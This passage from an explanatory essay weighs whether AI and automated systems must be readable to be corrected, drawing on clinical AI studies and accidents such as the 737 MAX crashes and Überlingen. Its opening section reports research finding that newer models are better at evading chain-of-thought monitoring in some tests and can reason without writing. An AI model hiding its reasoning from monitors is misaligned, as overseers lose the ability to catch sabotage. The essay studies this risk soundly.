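Later evidence suggests that avoiding looped designs would not be enough. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that some design changes improve this ability too. Training by reward and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become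 more capable, but call their own two measures imperfect. The business news site Inc. Russia reports that in some of their tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

The trend continued in OpenAI's next release that November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He thinks that, for now, monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

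### Giving up some capability

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed something close to the moderate form of the thesis. In its *Issue Brief* on chain-of-thought monitorability (2026), it suggests that developers might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It also recommends that, until other methods give as much insight, developers prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal.

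The Forum doesn't quantify "slightly". If a less legible design would cut the error rate from 2% to 1.8%, monitors and operators would have to correct a tenth of the legible model's errors to make up the difference, assuming they never override a correct answer and nobody corrects the other model's errors. The Forum adds that other considerations may outweigh legibility. For example, rewarding good reasoning directly might make a model safer even if it made the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

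Developers may also be able to make a model's reasoning easier to follow by using more computing instead of giving up accuracy. Inc. Russia reports on earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. A hospital might readily accept that when planning next month's treatment, but in an emergency, patients could die waiting for the longer reasoning.

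A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls this a collective action problem and discusses ways for developers to coordinate. Customers also can't easily reward the more careful company. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, and its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

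Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability. In an open letter, the three argued that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not adopt developments that reduce it further. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising such concerns. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI denies this and accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

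Showing every nurse the full chain of thought could also make it less faithful over time, unless developers resist the pressure to tidy it up. The Forum declines to recommend that developers publish the chain of thought, because public scrutiny could push them to train models to write more presentable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way, for a similar reason.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

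Some people think models that reason without words could turn out to be easier to interpret. Such a model passes a vector, a long list of numbers, from one step to the next instead of choosing a word. One vector can hold a thought that would otherwise take several sentences. If researchers learned to decode these vectors, they might need to interpret only one vector per thought, instead of working out how dozens of tokens affect one another.

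Rewarding a model for pleasant answers can also alter its written reasoning, because the model produces both by much the same process. Reasoning in vectors might be protected from this influence because vectors look nothing like finished text. If written reasoning will become unreliable anyway, preserving it could delay work on methods that will last longer.

Decoding is the weak point. One vector may combine many ideas, which could make it harder to interpret than a sentence, and the Forum judges that current methods for reading a network's internals do not yet give as much insight as a chain of thought. Even with a good decoder, an operator would be reading a post hoc explanation produced by a separate method, and someone would have to test whether it was faithful to the model's internal state.

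## Once an error is seen, can it be corrected?

Even when the displayed reasoning is faithful and someone finds a real fault in it, patients are safer only if that person can remove the fault without causing another. The clearest success comes from a large project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

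The pattern was real, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, according to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017). A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients like those who had survived because of intensive care.

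The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have dealt with it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma directly.

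Opacity therefore didn't stop anyone from fixing the asthma problem in the networks. It stopped them from finding out what else needed fixing.

### Editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible additive model, which also includes terms for some pairs of features:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the graph for one feature, and fᵢⱼ is the graph for a pair of features. For a yes-or-no outcome like death, g is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The model had 46 single features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

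The asthma graph showed the same lower risk as the old rule. An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and neither edit changes the rest of the calculation. Suppose β₀ is −2.1, a risk of about 11%. A patient's other features add 0.5 and asthma subtracts 0.4, for a total of −2.0 and a risk of 12%. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.6 and the risk to 17%. Redrawing it to add 0.4 raises the total to −1.2 and the risk to 23%. A hospital that admits everyone above 15% would admit this patient after either edit.

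The person editing the model can't determine the new value from the data and has to rely on medical knowledge instead. To measure how much risk asthma patients face without intensive care, a hospital would have to withhold that care from some of them, which Caruana considers unethical.

The repair may also lower the model's score on standard tests. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so a model that predicts low risk for asthma is more accurate on them. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that part of the model's high test accuracy comes from patterns like this. The unedited model would suit a health insurer predicting outcomes under normal care, but a hospital needs to repair it before using it to choose treatment. The more dangerous of two models could therefore have the higher test accuracy.

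Caruana also advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training and remove its term afterwards, presumably because a model trained without it could attach the same pattern to related features. Without an asthma column, for example, the model might to some extent treat wheezing as a sign of lower risk, and a reader would be less likely to recognise the error there.

The pneumonia model had other suspicious terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate before editing anything. That caution makes sense, because a wrong edit may harm every later patient it applies to.

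### Changing one concept for one patient

A doctor treating a single patient usually needs a smaller correction. A concept bottleneck model allows one, because it works in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In this formula, g is a neural network that turns the X-ray x into a list of predicted concepts ĉ, and f turns that list into the answer ŷ. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can replace its value, and the software runs f again.

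Suppose a simplified model scores joint narrowing, bone spurs and calcification from 0 to 3, then calculates the severity of arthritis as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.2 × calcification. For one knee it predicts scores of 2, 3 and 1, which give a severity of 2.6. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 3 to 0. The severity falls to 1.4, so the knee's grade, rounded on a scale from 0 to 3, drops from 3 to 1. The model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* used ten concepts and a small neural network for the last step, so a radiologist couldn't calculate the new severity by hand but could still see it after making a correction.

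Correcting some of the wrong concepts made the models substantially more accurate than standard networks. But the researchers simulated these corrections by entering the true values, so nobody had to spot the wrong concepts, and no right ones were changed by mistake. Doctors making the same number of edits would probably improve accuracy less.

### Why a correction may not reach the answer

If developers have added a channel for unnamed information, the apparent bone spur can still affect the last step after the radiologist has set that concept to zero. In a different design, a network predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same image, so editing a concept has no effect on the answer.

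A concept's score may also reflect more than that concept. If the model is poor at detecting bone spurs, its "bone spur" score may partly track the patient's age, for example, and the last step will have learned to use the score that way. Replacing the score with the true value could then make the answer worse. *Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends checking how accurately a model predicts each concept before trusting edits to it.

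Training also affects how well a correction works. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two common methods. In the independent method, developers train the last step on true concept values, so a doctor's "yes" or "no" is the kind of input it learned from. In the joint method, they train both steps together, and the last step learns from estimates such as a 70% probability of a bone spur. A doctor's "yes" is then entered as 100%, a value the last step may rarely have received in training.

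The independent version is better suited to typed corrections but can start out less accurate. On the bird photographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, it was wrong 24.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the joint version and 17.5% for the standard network. To match the standard network, people would have to correct about 27% of the independent version's errors but only 12% of the joint version's, assuming they never made a correct answer wrong. There was no such loss of accuracy on the knee X-rays.

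The bird model had 112 concepts, far more than anyone would check for each photograph, so someone has to decide which ones to check. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a principled way to correct concepts.

### Editing a language model

Language models have many more routes from input to answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could correct missed emergencies using what they see inside two such models. The test used 400 short clinical cases. Physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction.

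Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is designed to be readable and passes its calculation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, is an ordinary opaque model. Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen detected 65 (45%). Steerling also raised false alarms on 78 of the 256 harmless cases, and Qwen on 40. The researchers counted a hazard as detected when the answer contained certain phrases, which missed some urgent advice. With a better list of phrases, Steerling detected 43% and Qwen 73%. The models differ in many ways besides readability, so the gap doesn't measure how much readability reduces performance.

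To correct Steerling, the researchers took the 20 concepts that best separated detected from missed hazards for each case and set them all to a fixed value. They reported results for the 132 hazards a physician had written for the study. For Qwen, they tried several ways of changing the numbers inside the network and tested them on all 144 hazards. The table shows the best result for each method, along with the results of random changes to Steerling.

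| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard-related concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) | −3 |
| Qwen, hazard-related features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | +11 |
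| Qwen, steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | +15 |

Changing the hazard-related concepts left Steerling with 39 detections instead of 47, which was no better than changing random concepts (p = 0.84). The best setting switched off the concepts associated with hazards, which is the opposite of what a doctor would try.

Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of Steerling's concept values were below 0.01. The chosen concepts differed by only 0.002 on average between detected and missed hazards. They conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the answer and that most of the information bypasses them. A doctor could read and edit the concepts without changing most of what determines the answer. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because the models picked their words partly at random when the researchers recorded the original answers.

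Steering worked better. The researchers calculated the difference between Qwen's average internal values for hazards it had detected and for those it had missed, then added a multiple of this difference to the internal values while Qwen wrote its answer. A small multiple fixed five missed hazards and broke five correct detections. A multiple ten times larger raised the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80 of 144 (last row). These counts leave out the harmless cases, where pushing Qwen towards reporting hazards might cause more false alarms. The researchers also ran out of computing time before they could compare the strongest setting with a random change of the same size.

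The remaining errors are surprising because the information needed to correct them seemed to be inside Qwen. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from this and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things, so their difference doesn't mean much.

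The probe may also have had an easier task than Qwen. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell physician-written cases from real messages would score about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 on Qwen's first layer, before the network had done most of its processing, which suggests that it could identify many hazards from their wording.

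Both models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading models of 2026. The study covered one task and didn't try retraining, which might work better than changing a model while it runs. It is good evidence that developers should test whether edits work before calling a model correctable, but it doesn't rule out correcting larger models. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unedited and using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person.

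### Correcting an opaque model without reading it

Software can also correct an opaque model without anyone understanding its reasoning. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, added two small programs to image classifiers that diagnose skin lesions and prostate tissue. The first uses the probability the classifier gave to each diagnosis to estimate whether its answer is wrong. The second estimates whether the mistake is dangerous because it confuses malignant tissue with benign. If so, the software switches from the benign diagnosis to the most probable malignant one, or the reverse. For example, if the classifier gave 45% to a harmless mole and 30% to melanoma, the software might report melanoma.

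The programs reduced dangerous errors by 34.1% on the skin images, from about 220 to 145 in a test set of 1,512, and by 12.57% on the prostate images. These figures already account for correct answers that the programs made wrong. The programs take about a tenth of a millisecond per image, so they could act when a person wouldn't have time to.

But the first program often raises false alarms. Only 66% of the skin images and 49% of the prostate images it flagged had been misclassified. The method also doesn't show why the classifier failed. It could reduce the harm from an error like the asthma pattern only if its developers had examples with known correct answers, and the recorded outcomes in the pneumonia data were misleading.

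### Telling a system what it got wrong

With a language model, a doctor can also explain the mistake in words and let the model continue. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* with 300 cases from a cardiology department in China, a US hospital database and a set of teaching cases. They replayed each case in stages. At every stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then, chose tests and treatments, and decided whether the patient could go home.

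A correct final diagnosis often hid earlier mistakes. On the Chinese cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on these cases, but 35.2% of those runs included such a decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent.

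The researchers then took 150 of the errors, each the first in its run. They kept everything up to the error the same and let the system continue with different feedback. In some runs it received no feedback. In others it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In the rest it received a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians judged the next two stages without knowing which feedback the system had received.

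| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection alone | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejection alone resolved barely more errors than saying nothing. A correction with reasons resolved about three times as many, and it worked equally well whether it was written in a structured form or in ordinary prose.

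There is a strong argument that people correcting an AI need to know what it got wrong. A hospital could give doctors a button that rejects the AI's decision and claim to have human oversight. That may be enough if the doctor then takes over. But if the AI keeps managing the case, it will probably repeat the mistake unless someone who knows what was wrong tells it.

That knowledge can come from outside the system's internal reasoning. All the systems in the study were built on opaque language models, and the corrections drew on the patient's evidence, the system's decision and a description of the error. The result therefore supports systems that people can correct by giving reasons, even if no one can follow how those systems reach their decisions.

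A language model drafted these corrections according to a fixed scheme, and clinicians only reviewed them afterwards. They rated 72% of the corrections clinically valid and judged that 9% introduced a new risk. A cardiologist who knew the patient might write better ones, while a tired doctor with twenty patients might write "wrong, try again", which is close to rejection alone. The experiment also began after the error had been flagged, so it measured whether the error could be corrected but not whether a doctor would have noticed it.

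Some of the 150 decisions may not have been errors. An AI judge picked them out, and the clinicians' ratings confirmed only 84. For those 84, the advantage of a reasoned correction over rejection alone was slightly larger, at 54 percentage points, but the reasoned correction still led to more new problems, by 11 points. In a separate pilot, ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions and often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A readable system would give them more to discuss, but it wouldn't settle which treatment was right.

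### Fixing the error and restoring safety

The system resolved about 74 of every 100 errors that received a correction with reasons, but only about 40 of those 74 runs then stayed safe. In another 21, the system then created a new, potentially unsafe problem. In the remaining 13, the clinicians did not consider its next decision defensible.

Chen and colleagues think some of the new problems arose because the correction went out of date. Suppose a system has failed to treat a probable blood clot, and a doctor tells it to start a blood thinner. The next day a scan shows bleeding. The correction was right when the doctor gave it, but a system that keeps following it could kill the patient.

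The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a reasoned correction and 13% after rejection alone. If each affected run had one new problem, this accounts for about 4 of the 10.5 percentage points by which reasoned corrections did worse. Perhaps a system that changes its approach also makes more new decisions, giving it more chances to go wrong. The 10.5-point difference is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 19.1 points.

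Giving reasons is still safer than rejection alone, despite the extra problems. After rejection alone, the original error remained in about three-quarters of the runs, and at most 15% recovered safely, compared with about 40% when reasons were given. But a doctor who explains a mistake and sees it disappear shouldn't assume that the patient is safe. Someone needs to check the next few decisions and withdraw the correction if new evidence contradicts it.

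The share of errors that operators have to notice also depends on whether we count resolved errors or safe recoveries. In the earlier example, operators had to correct half of the readable system's errors to match an opaque system that made half as many. If they could repair 74% of the errors they noticed, they would have to notice about 68% of all errors. If they could repair only 40%, they couldn't correct half even if they noticed every error.

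## What has happened when people could, or could not, overrule a machine?

In most experiments on correcting AI systems, participants know that their mistakes won't kill anyone. Accident investigators study events in which people did die, or easily could have, and they often reconstruct, to the second, what each person saw and did. The 737 MAX crashes and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, happened because a machine went wrong and nobody overruled it in time. At Überlingen in Germany and at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, people overruled a machine that was right. Only the car in Tempe is likely to have used machine learning. The other machines followed rules that engineers had written, so these accidents are better evidence about correction than about neural networks.

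### Pilots who had never heard of MCAS

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019). The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the nose is too high for the air flowing over the wings. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the following March. The Phnom Penh Post reports that the pilots of both aircraft struggled to control MCAS as they went down.

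MCAS relied on a single sensor. On the Lion Air jet that sensor was miscalibrated, and the airline's maintenance crews hadn't noticed. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push a level aircraft towards the ground even when working exactly as designed. The pilots were right to want the nose up, because MCAS was acting on a false reading.

Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. The pilots could read their instruments and feel the nose dropping, but they had no way to know which part of the aircraft was causing it. In Burrell's terms, this opacity came from what the company did not disclose rather than from the software's complexity, since an engineer could have explained the basic rule to the crew in a minute.

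The case therefore supports the weak form of the thesis, but not the moderate or strong form. Telling pilots about MCAS would not have made it less accurate, so nobody had to choose between accuracy and a system that pilots could understand.

It is harder to say how many lives the information would have saved. The same aircraft had control problems on its previous flight, and that crew landed it, so pilots could sometimes survive the fault without an explanation. Pilots who knew about MCAS might still have failed to respond in time, with the ground approaching and other warnings to deal with.

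Boeing later announced changes to MCAS. The system would turn on only if both of the aircraft's sensors agreed, and only once in response to a wrong reading. Pilots would always be able to overpower it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also promised to update its manuals and training.

Comparing two sensors lowers the error rate. In an invented example, if each sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, and the faults are independent, both will do so on one flight in ten billion. But the faults may not be independent, because a mechanic who miscalibrates one sensor might miscalibrate the other in the same way. The new design also leaves the aircraft without MCAS whenever the sensors disagree, including on the rare flight where it would have helped.

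The other two software changes raise the repair rate, c, because pilots can now overpower the system by pulling back on the column, even if they don't know what they are pulling against. Only the new manuals and training make the system more readable. Boeing, which had an obvious interest in reassuring airlines, claimed that the software changes alone would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from recurring. If that is right, the pilots needed to be able to overpower the system even more than they needed to understand it.

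### A driver looking at her phone

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The driver could have overridden the car but didn't do so in time. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs what the car's software did in the last few seconds.

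| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between those two predictions |
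| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Uber's software probably used machine learning to recognise objects in traffic, as such software usually does. But the worst faults were in explicit design choices around it. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It then had no record that she had been walking steadily across the road, so it predicted that she would stay put or travel along a lane like a vehicle. The designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

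The second design choice was the one-second delay. Uber worried that the software would brake violently for emergencies that didn't exist, so when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber was in effect relying on the driver to catch real emergencies, but the system gave no alert at the start of that second, in which the car travelled nearly 20 metres.

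After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its own limits. It couldn't, so its design called only for gradual slowing, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

The earlier errors had left little time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the woman and needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's limits on braking. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, the car could have stopped without the driver braking.

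The driver could take control by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. A tablet showed her the route and the car's movement, but the report doesn't say that it showed the changing classifications. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision.

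A more readable display would probably not have saved the woman, and might have given the driver another reason to look away from the road. The driver needed to see a person in the road and brake, which an attentive driver could do without knowing that the software had classified the woman as a bicycle. A loud alert several seconds earlier would have been more useful than an explanation.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which resembles the automation bias that psychologists find in the laboratory. She had completed the same test route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times in all. It is hard to stay ready for an emergency on a drive that has so often been uneventful, and the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to plan for this.

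Uber had also disabled a protection that didn't depend on the driver's attention. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

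The Tempe accident gives little support to any form of the thesis that relies on an operator to catch errors as they happen. It gives more support to making systems readable for developers. Because the car had recorded each classification and prediction, investigators could trace the failure to particular rules, and Uber changed them. Its software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even if that can only reduce the impact. Uber's engineers could have found both of the original rules in their own design before the accident, but even readable faults have to be looked for.

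### Two instructions that would each have worked

At Überlingen, a crew overruled a machine on the orders of an air traffic controller whose plan would also have worked. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS II, a system that warns crews about nearby aircraft and, if a collision still threatens, advises them to climb or descend. TCAS II doesn't use machine learning. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives the sequence of events.

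An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were on a collision course, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS II, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed its advisory and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

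Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that TCAS II's first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed them. But the BFU concludes that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS II hadn't reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed above the Tupolev by roughly that distance.

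The formula for R treats each case separately, so it doesn't capture this kind of failure. Overruling TCAS II was fatal because another crew was obeying it at the same time. The BFU argues that the system makes sense only if crews all over the world comply with it. It says pilots should follow an advisory at once and tell the controller afterwards, because they have no better basis for a decision. This is close to saying that nobody should be able to correct the machine in the last half-minute before a collision.

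The Tupolev's crew could read the advice but lacked some of the information they needed to judge it. A small display showed them the other aircraft and its relative height, but they didn't know that the Boeing's crew had received the opposite advice. The controller then told them the traffic was ahead to their right, when the Boeing was ahead to their left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was dealing with another aircraft and didn't hear it.

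The crew's choice also wasn't reckless by the standards they had learned. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS II as an additional aid. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. The manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. With this guidance, a crew could understand both instructions and still not know which one took priority. The BFU counts these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

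Controllers at a neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe had noticed the danger earlier, when a conflict alarm sounded more than two minutes before the collision. They tried 11 times to phone Zurich, but technicians had disconnected its direct lines for maintenance. The rules didn't allow them to instruct aircraft under Zurich's control without consulting Zurich first. In the formula's terms, they had noticed the error, but their chance of repairing it was close to zero.

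### Rules and tables

TCAS II can reverse its advice when a crew does the opposite of what it recommended. Telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev was still descending might have saved both aircraft. But TCAS II reverses only if four conditions hold:

- The new direction must promise more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
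- At least nine seconds must have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds must remain before the predicted collision.

The designers wrote these conditions to keep the system from changing its advice so often that pilots stopped trusting it. At Überlingen, not all the conditions were met. The second probably failed, because the two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height.

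Anyone who reads the list can see how it could fail when two aircraft descend side by side. Engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol calculated that it would have reversed the advice and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction. Readable rules can help engineers find a fault and decide how to fix it, but the fix has to be installed on the aircraft before it can protect anyone.

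ACAS X, a newer family of systems intended to succeed TCAS II, replaces much of this hand-written logic with tables that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers describe how aircraft are likely to move and assign a cost to each bad outcome, such as a collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversal. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation s, it finds the lowest expected cost V(s) by comparing every possible advisory a:

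V(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next situation, and P(s′ | s, a) is its probability after advisory a. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and five to an alert. If the chance of a collision is one in 1,000 when the system stays silent, the expected penalty for silence is ten points. If advising a climb reduces that chance to one in 10,000, the expected penalty is six points, five for the alert and one for the remaining risk, so the system advises a climb. If the chance of a collision under silence were one in 5,000, the expected penalty for silence would be only two points, less than the penalty for an alert, so the system would stay silent.

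This is optimisation rather than machine learning in the usual sense, because the computer works from a model that engineers wrote instead of learning from examples. Engineers can read the costs and the model, but the finished table is much harder to follow because each entry depends on many possible futures. An engineer who dislikes one piece of advice has to change a cost or the model, whereas in TCAS II she could simply delete a condition. She then has to recalculate the table and test it again, because the change may affect advice in many other situations.

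The two systems are almost equally readable to a pilot. The BFU says crews should begin to respond to a TCAS II advisory within five seconds, which is too little time to work through either four conditions or a table. Readability here matters mainly to the engineers who test the system and the investigators who study its failures.

### A light that showed the wrong thing

The operators at Three Mile Island had much more time than the Tupolev's crew, and they still overruled a machine that was right. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the nuclear plant opened correctly when pressure rose, then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the mechanical fault should have caused only a minor incident, but what people did next turned it into a major accident.

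The plant's emergency cooling started automatically and pumped in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. It used no machine learning, and everyone in the control room understood its purpose. But the operators had learned to watch the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The level there was high, so they thought the reactor's whole cooling system was filling up, and they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The reactor was actually losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

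The Commission found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, including cleanup and replacement electricity, assuming the plant could be repaired.

The operators relied on a light that showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. They took it to mean that the valve had closed, and disregarded other signs that it hadn't. Like an unfaithful explanation, the light was easy to read but misrepresented what was happening inside the machine.

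More information didn't solve the problem either. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Much of the evidence was open to inspection in principle, but the plant wasn't readable by the definition used here, because a trained operator couldn't follow it in the time available.

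Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but didn't consider their mistake the fundamental cause. Their training and emergency procedures hadn't prepared them for a leak of this kind. Regulators had concentrated on large breaks in the pipes, although a 1974 safety study had found small ones much more likely.

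Operators had made nearly the same mistake in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

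Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same events at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns, but nobody passed a clear instruction to the people who ran the plants. As with CP 112, experts had understood the fault before the accident, but what they knew didn't reach the place where it was needed.

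Three Mile Island is evidence against correctability without readability. If the operators had been unable to cut back the pumps, the core would have survived. The accident is weaker evidence against readability, because a light showing the valve's true position might have led them to close the backup valve within minutes. It matters most for the moderate form of the thesis, because accepting more machine errors in exchange for human correction depends on operators getting an accurate picture of the machine.

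### Corrections that leave no accident behind

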